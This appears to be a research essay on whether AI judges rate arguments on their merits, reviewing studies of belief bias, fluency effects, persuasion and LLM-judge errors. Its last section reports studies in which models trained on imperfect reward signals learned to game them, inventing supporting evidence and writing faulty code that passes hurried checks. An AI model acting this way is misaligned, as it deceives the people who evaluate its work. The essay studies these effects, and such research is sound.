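Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. A product of 0.25 means a reader who was completely convinced should now be 75 percent confident. Suppose someone argues that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true. Z then has a 75 percent chance. Refuting X would reduce this to 50 percent, which is a third lower, so a critique of X has a centrality of about a third. The overall score starts from the product of centrality and strength and is adjusted up or down for insight, clarity and errors.

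Specifying a convinced reader reduces disagreement because raters no longer start from their own views of the position. Other rules serve the same purpose. Raters have to imagine that they haven't yet thought of any objections, so a familiar point gets as much credit as a new one. A critique that only expresses disagreement gets a low score. For example, a critique of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, gets a strength of 0 if it says only that most philosophers reject dualism. That may be evidence about the conclusion, but only reasons about the subject itself count under the rubric.

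Raters still can't avoid judging what is true. When they can't check a claim, they score its correctness by how likely they think it is. If a position depends on God existing and a critique gives a few reasons to deny that, whether the rater believes in God will affect the critique's strength score. Cooper and colleagues admit this, but found that raters disagreed much more often about what a text meant than about what was true.

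### A good verdict with a bad reason

Separate scales let raters score a critique's strength apart from its centrality, as the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument show. All three raters gave both critiques the full 1.00 for centrality, because failing to derive an "ought" from an "is" would defeat the argument's whole point. For strength, they gave 0, 0 and 0.10 to the critique that places the fault in the first premise, and all three gave 1.00 to the one that places it in the second.

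Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique 0.9 overall, 0.9 for strength and a perfect score for correctness. Its explanation included the fact that the first premise only "describes a belief", which should have been enough to reject the critique. But it then treated the "ought" inside the belief as part of what the premise claims. Reporting a belief doesn't mean endorsing it, just as a newspaper that reports someone's belief in ghosts isn't claiming that ghosts exist.

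Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong answer without much thought. Adding examples to the prompt made models reason more carefully and prevented some of these failures. The critique's verdict on the argument was right, which may have made the bad reason given for it easier to miss.

### Eight hours of discussion

To test how well people agreed, Cooper and colleagues had six people rate critiques from the same set of 52, which covered 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. They scored the critiques independently, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a score only in response to a specific point, never just because the others disagreed.

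The measure of disagreement runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1. The gap in overall scores has a weight of 0.5, the gap in centrality times strength has a weight of 0.2, and the gaps on the other scales share the remaining 0.3. For the weak Aunt Dahlia critique, for example, Opus 4's error relative to Emery Cooper's scores was 0.73 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1).

Each rater's average distance from the group's eventual average was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the meetings and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. Many of the large differences had simple causes. Raters had read a text differently, demanded different amounts of detail before calling a position refuted, or guessed badly at what share of a critique's claims were true.

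After the discussion, nearly all the large disagreements between any two raters had shrunk to 0.3 or less. A gap of 0.3 is still noticeable, because on the overall scale it separates a critique that poses a significant problem for the position (0.5) from one that poses a fairly minor problem (0.2).

Three disagreements stayed large. One was about what a text meant, and the raters continued to find each other's readings implausible.

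Another case concerned an argument that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, and the other three gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. How convincing the comparison seems depends on the reader's intuitions about freedom, which also strongly influence whether they accept the position.

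The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. One rater gave it 0.13 and another 0.70, because they disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken that right into account.

Two of the three lasting disagreements were therefore about political values, where judges would most like to separate the argument from the conclusion. But Cooper and colleagues also mention a critique whose strength raters largely agreed on, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. This is the most direct evidence for their thesis, though it is only one case.

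### Did the raters agree less about conclusions?

Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions "can reduce subjectivity substantially but cannot fully eliminate it". The word "reduce" implies a comparison, but they don't report how much the raters agreed about the conclusions. They could have asked each rater how probable every position's conclusion was, then compared the spread of those answers with the spread of scores for the critiques. Without that comparison, the test shows that the raters could largely agree about arguments, but not that they agreed more about them than about conclusions.

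The difference could be smaller than the thesis suggests. The raters were a small circle of colleagues and collaborators, and most had helped create the dataset, so they may have shared many views about philosophy and AI. Many of the critiques were also poor. The average overall score was a little above 0.3, and it is easier to agree that a critique is hopeless than to agree on how good a decent one is. The raters found it hardest to settle on scores in the middle of the strength scale.

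The dataset also depends heavily on one person. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and was the only rater for at least 600 of them. In the dispute about freedom and legs, a model that agreed with the other three raters would lose marks wherever Cooper's rating was the standard.

The figures from after the discussion show what careful people can reach together in a day's work. Most evaluators mark alone, so the figures from before the discussion are more relevant. Those figures are slightly flattering, though, because the group average includes each rater's own final scores. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, but the other raters usually did and may have taken extra care.

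None of this makes the ratings bad. Rating even a short critique typically took 5 to 15 minutes, far longer than most crowdworkers spend. The release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, describes the data as "half-baked" but very high quality compared with typical AI datasets, and both descriptions seem fair.

### How close do models come to the experts?

The most informative comparison uses critiques that Cooper and another person both rated. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, did best of the models tested, but its scores were further from Cooper's first ratings than those of any of her colleagues:

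| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's error | GPT-5's error on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 had larger errors than the people did, but the gap was not extreme: human errors were about two-thirds to four-fifths the size of the model's. On the 52 test critiques, GPT-5's distance from the group's final average was 0.169, while no person's first attempt had a distance above 0.127.

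Most models were much worse. Only a few of the best had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than a program that always gives the dataset's average. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made surprisingly little difference. It slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1's ranking of critiques and slightly worsened Claude Sonnet 4's. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies train this ability mainly on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

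These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report on an enlarged dataset of 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the results, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Human ratings are noisy, so an ideal judge would score only about 85. In August 2026 the best models were well below that, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach it in about a year.

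Reasoning before answering may also help more than it did. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up on the same data, reports a ranking error of 0.065 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it scores immediately and 0.050 when it reasons first. The follow-up also shows that weaker judges can improve with training. Of 100 test critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or lower, Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, scored about a fifth at 0.9 or higher. After training on expert ratings of other critiques, it scored none of them that high.

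That is a large improvement, but a model trained on Cooper's ratings learns to predict her ratings. If her opinion of a conclusion ever affected them, the model would learn that too, and doing so would improve its test results.

### Cigarettes, addiction and belief bias

Psychologists have used syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, to study this problem. Logic settles whether a syllogism is valid, so researchers can tell when a person's opinion of the conclusion has led to a wrong answer. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England a set of syllogisms, most of them embedded in short prose passages. The students had to assume that all the information was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

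One of the arguments is that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. The same premises do prove that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people don't believe.

Across three experiments, these percentages of students said that the conclusion followed:

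| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. When logic and belief agreed, 92 percent of the answers were correct, but when they conflicted only 27 percent were. Later experiments ruled out several other explanations, since the bias remained when students saw the premises without the surrounding passage and when they didn't have to explain their answers. It also remained in the third experiment, where the instructions stressed that students should say yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed.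 Telling judges to ignore whether they agree is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The students also responded to logic, accepting more valid arguments than invalid ones in every experiment. The difference was larger when the conclusion was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with uncritically and check the reasoning only when they disagree. Alternatively, some students may not have fully understood that a conclusion has to follow necessarily, and thought it was enough that the premises didn't rule it out.

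The students' explanations fit the idea that some of them weren't checking the premises. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers aloud. On the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises gave the correct answer, compared with only 5 of the other 23. An evaluator might therefore do better by restating the premises before giving a mark. But the students who mentioned the premises may have already been reasoning more carefully, and some of the explanations may have been rationalisations.

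### Does belief change the ranking or only the threshold?

Later research suggests a more limited kind of bias. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 participants had said how confident they were in each answer. A believable conclusion made people more willing to call an argument valid, whatever its logic. Overall, believability didn't change how well they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones, though this varied between individuals. Comparing the percentages of people who accept each argument can be misleading, because when nearly everyone accepts an invalid argument, a valid one can't be accepted much more often.

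A judge with this kind of bias is like a marker who adds ten marks to every essay whose conclusion she likes. She can still correctly rank the essays in favour of surrogacy among themselves, and likewise the essays against it, but she makes mistakes when she compares essays from opposite sides. If most judges' opinions affect them this way, their rankings of arguments for the same conclusion deserve more trust than their comparisons between opposing arguments.

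It also affects how to read the results for the rated critiques. Cooper and colleagues' main ranking measure compares critiques only with other critiques of the same position. If a model biased against utilitarianism overrated every critique of it by the same amount, their order would stay the same and the measure wouldn't detect the bias. The measures based on absolute scores could detect it, provided that the human raters didn't share it.

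Readers can sometimes be right to use their prior beliefs when judging an argument. If an apparently good argument ends in an absurd conclusion, one of its premises is probably false, and a sensible reader goes back to look for it. The students in Plymouth could not justify using their beliefs this way, because they had to assume that the premises were true. An essay marker has to decide whether the premises are acceptable, so she can reasonably read more closely when she doubts the conclusion. Her doubts become a bias if she lowers the mark without finding anything wrong, or if she never reads as closely when she agrees.

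### Content effects in language models

A content effect occurs when an argument's subject matter changes how someone judges its form. Belief bias is one example. In 2024, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reported similar behaviour in language models, which learn many beliefs about the world from their training texts.

By 2026 the problem had its own competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, in which models judge syllogisms that agree or conflict with common knowledge. As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the organisers measure a model's accuracy and also its content effect, which reflects how much accuracy varies with validity and plausibility. The combined score is:

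*accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))*

A model keeps its full accuracy if it has no content effect, but loses a large part of it if it is right mainly when logic and common sense agree. Ordinary accuracy can hide this problem if most of the test questions pair valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones.

Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't necessarily help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a syllogism concluding that no birds are cows. The conclusion is true, but the premises don't support it. For example, the fact that some mammals aren't birds doesn't rule out that some birds are cows. The model called the syllogism "a classic example of a valid deductive argument". Similar failures appeared consistently when logic and belief conflicted, so the model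 often just justified the believable answer in its written reasoning.

A more effective remedy is to remove the content. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a method that reduces each syllogism to its bare structure before judging it, which substantially lowers the content effect while keeping accuracy high. Replacing "birds" and "cows" with letters leaves nothing to believe or disbelieve, and it doesn't change validity, which depends only on form. But if a letter replaced "surrogacy" in an essay, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the premises were acceptable or the evidence sufficient, so the method can't be used for most of the work of scoring reasonableness.

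Models can also favor conclusions they have already reached. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a belief properly when new evidence conflicts with it. It covers default reasoning, which uses general rules that have exceptions, and inheritance reasoning, in which members of a category take on its properties. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and was usually stronger for default reasoning. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

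Qwen3-32B is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably make few mistakes on arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Their judgments of long essays on contested questions are harder to check, because no logical calculation can show which ones are wrong.

### When a party leader approves

Motivated reasoning is reasoning directed towards a conclusion the person wants to reach. It usually involves a loyalty or a wish, whereas people can show belief bias even when they don't care about the conclusion. In a 2013 study by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, Americans read arguments for and against oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a proposed immigration law. When the researchers described the two parties as polarised on an issue, people moved towards their own party's position and rated the arguments for it as stronger. Neither happened when people read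 the same arguments without being told that the parties were polarised.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated this and three other political studies with ten language models. The original studies had 8,558 participants in total. The models received the same information, cues and questions, but weren't told to play a person with a particular party or background. No model's opinions correlated strongly with people's across the different versions of the questions. The models' average correlations ranged from slightly negative to 0.42.

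Two of the studies also asked how strong the arguments were. Pate and colleagues checked whether support for a policy rose and fell with the rated strength of the case for it, minus the rated strength of the case against. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated:

| | Oil drilling and the DREAM Act | Tax cuts and the Student Success Act |
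|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| o3-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Pate and colleagues treat the lower figures as a weakness, because a model that finds the case for a policy stronger ought to support the policy more. This is a fair criticism of a model meant to form opinions, but the figures are harder to interpret for a model meant to judge arguments. People's high figures partly reflect this reasoning, but they may also reflect party loyalty, which can affect both answers. A model with a lower figure might be keeping its opinion separate from its assessment of the arguments, or it might just be giving inconsistent answers.

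Pate and colleagues also found that models' ratings of argument strength matched people's only moderately in one study and hardly at all in the other. But if party cues distorted the human ratings, a perfect judge wouldn't match them either.

A model whose judgments don't change with party cues can still be politically biased. Pate and colleagues cite earlier research that found most models lean left, and a constant bias wouldn't show up as a response to a cue. They also cite work by Dash and colleagues, who found human-like motivated reasoning in models that had been given a political identity. An LLM judge told to imagine a particular audience may therefore imitate that audience's loyalties as well as its knowledge.

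Many of the models often declined to answer. Only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies, and four of the five reasoning models gave too few in at least two. Whether a model answered often depended on what information the question contained. If a judge declines to mark some essays because of their subject or the cues in them, the average of its remaining marks may be misleading. Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and some may have been trained on the original studies, which appeared between 2013 and 2016.

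### Overlooking a fallacy when the answer is right

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The method is invalid, but a teacher who checks only the answer will give it full marks. LLM judges can make the same mistake when they recognise a correct final answer and pay too little attention to the steps. Researchers call this fallacy-oversight bias, one of the biases covered by CALM, a 2024 framework by Ye and colleagues for testing LLM judges.

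Some of the usual tests of judges can't show whether a judge rates an argument apart from its conclusion. JudgeBench, for example, asks a judge to choose between two responses to a question about knowledge, logic, mathematics or code, and the right choice is the response with the objectively correct answer. A judge could therefore get a perfect score by checking the answers and ignoring the reasoning.

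Current LLM judges are not that consistent. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the wrong responses in JudgeBench to exploit the judges' biases while changing the outcome as little as possible. The average error rate across seven fairly small models rose by 6.9 percentage points, with the largest increase in mathematics. On a harder test built with the same method, four of five stronger models did no better than guessing. An LLM judge can therefore choose a wrong answer because of its presentation, as well as overlook bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

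On a contested question, the judge has no agreed answer to check against, but it may have an opinion. If it treats that opinion as the correct answer, it may stop looking for faults in essays that agree with it, as the students in Plymouth seem to have done with cigarettes. The two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument can show when a judge is doing this, because they reach the same correct verdict and differ only in their reasons.

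## Does scoring reasonableness reward fluency over accuracy?

Claude Opus 4 praised the weaker critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument for its precision and clarity, even though the critique objected to the wrong premise. One such case could be an accident, but if judges regularly credit fluent writing with reasons it doesn't contain, a reasonableness score will partly measure fluency. Psychologists were studying this weakness in human judges long before language models were used to mark essays.

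### Dr. Fox's lecture

In a 1973 study, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as Dr. Fox and gave him an impressive, invented biography. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes the talk as a mix of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The 55 people in the three audiences included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. On a questionnaire afterwards, they described the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

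The study had no second lecture for comparison, and nobody tested what the audiences had learned. Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, therefore showed 207 students one of six videotapes of the same actor, this time on the biochemistry of memory. The scripts covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points. The actor delivered each script once with humour, warmth and enthusiasm and once flatly. The students then rated the lecture and took a test of 26 questions:

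| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Students gave the fullest lecture clearly better ratings than the one with 14 points when the delivery was flat, but ratings didn't differ significantly between lectures when it was lively. Every group filled in the same questionnaire, so the ratings could reflect differences in content, but not when the lecturer was entertaining.

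Lively delivery also raised test scores. Students who heard four points from an entertaining speaker scored as well as students who heard 26 from a dull one, so they weren't obviously wrong to rate their lecture at least as highly. Ware and Williams admitted that the lively lectures may only have made students try harder on the test. That seems likely for the four-point version, which covered too little to teach students many of the answers.

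Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new groups of students, and every group again rated the lecture highly. Naftulin and his colleagues had thought in 1973 that their audience believed they had learned something. But when Peer and Babad asked directly, the students said they had enjoyed the lecture and had not learned from it. People may therefore give a high overall mark while judging the content accurately, and that judgment can be missed unless they are asked for it separately.

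### Easy to read, easy to believe

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone takes in information. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed in 1999 that it can affect judgments of truth. They gave people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at chance level, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often. Most people don't know where Osorno is, so they had little else to base their answers on.

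Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect is better established. Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies in 2010 and found that people rate statements as truer when they have encountered them before. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made people more willing to accept that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, even when they knew that the skirt is called a kilt. An essay that states its thesis in every paragraph may benefit in the same way.

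Some researchers hoped that the effect would also work in reverse, with hard-to-read text making people think more carefully. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that students solved more trick questions when they appeared in a faint, difficult font. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the font had no effect on how many questions people solved. This suggests that making scripts harder to read would not make examiners mark them more carefully.

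Early experiments suggested that a picture of a brain makes a scientific article more convincing, but Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) found almost no effect in ten replications with about 2,000 people. Irrelevant words about the brain had a larger effect in experiments by Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008). Novices and students on a neuroscience course found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when the explanations included a useless sentence about brain scans. Neuroscience experts did not, presumably because they could tell that the sentence explained nothing.

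Specialists, however, can mark a writer down for plain prose. Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers in simpler language, keeping the content the same, and asked 32 management faculty members to rate the competence of the research. They rated the simple version below the original in all four cases. Armstrong took this as modest evidence that academics are impressed by writing they can't understand. But he had also written more difficult versions of two of the conclusions, and these scored slightly below the originals too, so the faculty seem to have preferred prose that sounded like their journals. If so, what counts as fluent depends on the reader, and a judge who reads mostly academic papers may undervalue a good argument in ordinary English.

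In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked about 280 undergraduates to rate the profundity of ten meaningless sentences that websites had assembled from impressive words, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the average rating was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students gave an average of 3 or more. Students who did better on tests of reflective thinking gave lower ratings. The results show that correct grammar and solemn vocabulary can earn credit without any content. But calling a sentence profound is very different from accepting an argument, and none of these sentences gave reasons that the students could assess. Generous readers may also have supplied a meaning that the websites hadn't.

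### BABEL

Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, did the same to machines in 2014. With students from MIT and Harvard he built BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, which turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. For the keyword "privacy" it wrote, "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." A commercial essay-scoring program gave that essay 5.4 out of 6. BABEL essays also got high marks from e-rater, a program that the Educational Testing Service uses on the GRE, the American admissions test for graduate study, though in the real exam a person also reads every essay.

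These programs had learned to predict human marks from things they could count, such as length, rare words and connecting phrases. The predictions were good because students with large vocabularies who write at length also tend to argue better. BABEL's essays had the rare words and the length without the argument. The problem had not shown up in years of close agreement between the programs and human markers, because no student had ever handed in an essay like that.

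In 2018, researchers at the Educational Testing Service described a filter they had developed in response, which recognises BABEL essays. The filter stops only that kind of nonsense, and the scoring program still can't tell whether an essay makes sense. A current LLM judge would almost certainly identify BABEL's output as gibberish, so the harder cases today are texts that make sense but are wrong.

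### Do the most persuasive debaters argue best?

Readers tend to find modern language models' arguments convincing. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether the arguments deserve to convince them. They used their platform, PERSUASIO, to stage 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine configurations of three language models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). Each model debated alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database. All debaters argued for assigned left-wing or right-wing positions.

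Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters for persuasiveness by showing crowdworkers pairs of four-turn excerpts and asking whose arguments were more persuasive. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs. The researchers based a separate "logical" ranking on the results of the debates, which followed Henry Prakken's rules for persuasion dialogues. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a human took part, the debate was a draw.

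The nine model configurations took the top nine places for persuasiveness. An undergraduate who ranked 15th for persuasiveness came first in the logical ranking, while the two most persuasive configurations dropped to 13th and 14th. Robinson and colleagues write that six humans reached the logical top ten, but their table lists five. They conclude there is a systematic gap between rhetorical fluency and argumentative strength.

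Their table supports a much milder conclusion. The two rankings disagree on the order of 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters, or 38 percent, while two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half. The models also did better than the humans in the logical ranking, with an average place of 8 against about 14, and the bottom eight were all human. Since the models held the top nine places for persuasiveness, any change in their average place had to be a drop.

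The main weakness is that a debater loses on logic only by admitting that an objection is decisive, so one that ignores every good objection can't lose. Cephalus would have lost to Socrates as soon as he sensibly conceded. Each model also had to detect its own defeat, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others. The logical ranking may therefore measure obstinacy as much as logic. There was also no check on whether the debaters' premises were true.

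The persuasiveness ranking also has problems, though smaller ones. Individual crowdworkers agreed little about which excerpt was better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.188), although the overall ranking was almost the same for men and women, and for left-leaning and centrist readers. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests. The models were compared with undergraduates, some of whom were unsure what "left-wing" and "right-wing" meant. The study is decent evidence that readers prefer the models' debating to these students', but weak evidence that the models' reasoning was worse than it sounded.

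### Good Polish, bad law

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes about public contracts, and its entrance exam marks legal substance and language separately. Candidates write a judgment in an invented case, for up to 90 points on substance and 10 on style and language. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three language models take the 2025 exam under the usual time limit. The official committee marked the judgments. GPT-4o then marked them too, with the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis in its prompt:

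| Author of the judgment | Substance: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language: committee | Language: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The committee gave all three judgments no points for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28. Claude had cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem, but its judgment looked professional enough to impress even the committee at first, and one member said "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

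For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the human marks and GPT-4o's marks almost match for language but are at least 50 points apart for substance. We would expect this if GPT-4o had given high marks for substance because the prose was good. But good prose can't explain Bielik's result. The committee found Bielik's judgment too terse to understand, yet GPT-4o gave it 77 for substance and 8 for language. If GPT-4o gave nearly everything a high mark, that would explain all three results.

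The comparison covers only three texts, and the committee knew that machines had written them, though its members thought the errors were too serious for that to matter. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Still, it missed the errors even though it had been given the right answer, which no judge of a contested question has.

### What moves an LLM judge?

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because somebody can check the answers. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave LLM judges two solutions to the same problem and asked which were correct. When only the stronger model was right, the best judge picked its solution almost every time in some comparisons, but when only the weaker model was right, judges often picked its solution less than 20 percent of the time. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. They could predict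 70 to 75 percent of the verdicts from features such as the sequence of nouns and verbs, without following the mathematics.

This doesn't prove that the judges were marking style. Stronger models write differently and are right more often, so style is a clue to correctness, and a judge that can't follow a calculation does well on average by relying on style. But style misleads the judge when a good writer makes a mistake.

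Judges also seem to prefer familiar text. Three studies from 2024 that Stephan and colleagues cite found evidence that LLM judges favour their own output. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer models, tested on tasks from its own work, preferred their own output to better human work. Koki Wataoka and colleagues suggested in 2024 that one cause may be low perplexity, which means that a model can easily predict each next word of a text. The judges they tested gave such texts higher ratings than human raters did, whether or not the judges had written them. This is a close machine counterpart to processing fluency, and it could lead a model to favour its own writing, which it can usually predict very easily. A less superficial explanation is that a model that makes a mistake because it learned something false will probably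 fail to notice the mistake when it marks the answer.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied models that judge answers to questions about pictures. When a plain, plausible explanation accompanied an answer, most of the judges became more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On average they did not become clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the explanations mainly made them more lenient, much as believable conclusions do with people. More persuasive rhetoric had no more effect on average than a plain explanation, and empty filler did not have the effect. The judges apparently responded to what looked like a reason for the particular answer, rather than to polish alone.

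*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates, writing short arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups decided the cases. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 percent to more than 90 percent of trials, depending on the judge. Sides were assigned at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if it made no difference who wrote the argument.

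Some of that is appropriate, because a better advocate may find better points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocates argue against copies of themselves. One copy had seen a summary of the arguments made by the lawyers in the real case, and the other hadn't. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, so legal content mattered. But its share of the wins was only 51 to 68 percent, and Suttle and Lillis could not determine how much of the rest was due to rhetoric.

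Swapping the order of the two sides changed the verdict in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the judge, even though order doesn't affect the strength of a legal argument. The highest rate was for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which had also seemed the least persuadable judge. Better advocates had little more success with it, mostly because it could barely distinguish them from worse ones. A judge that is unmoved by eloquence may therefore also be insensitive to the quality of the reasons.

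Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when chance alone would produce agreement on about 90. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the LLM judges did. The LLM judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The LLM judges were reacting to something the graduates didn't think important, which could have been style or a legal point the graduates missed.

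### When writers are trained on the score

A judge with a modest weakness for polish can still be useful for marking essays. It becomes more dangerous when developers use its scores to train a model, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a score is the sum of points for reasons and points for polish, and that the two vary independently and follow the usual bell curve. When we pick out high-scoring texts, the share of their advantage that comes from better reasons is, on average:

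*variance of reasons ÷ (variance of reasons + variance of polish)*

Across a class of students, the points for reasons might have a standard deviation of 2 and the points for polish a standard deviation of 1. The variances are then 4 and 1, so 80 percent of a top essay's advantage comes from its reasons. The correlation between the score and the quality of the reasons is about 0.89, and most researchers would be very happy with a judge that accurate.

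Now suppose the same judge compares many answers from one language model to one question. The answers will often give much the same reasons, so the standard deviation for reasons might be only 0.5, while that for polish stays at 1. Reasons' share of the variance falls to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20 percent. Polish now accounts for the other 80 percent, even though the judge hasn't changed. Training repeats this selection thousands of times, and the model learns whatever the winning answers had in common.

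Some ways of raising a reasonableness score could also make the reasons worse. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI optimised language models against an imperfect reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. As optimisation continued, the imperfect model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell.

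Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found something similar with human judges in 2024. They trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that score well with a predictor of human approval. People then had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. Though nobody had asked them to, some models had learned to choose or invent supporting evidence, and others had learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried person would run.

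These are old models, and developers now train on many tasks that a program can check. That helps with code and mathematics, but a program can't check the answer to a contested question. Wen and colleagues needed to know which answers were wrong to discover that people were approving more of them. If a developer trained a model on reasonableness scores for essays about surrogacy, the scores would rise in much the same way whether the essays became wiser or only more convincing.

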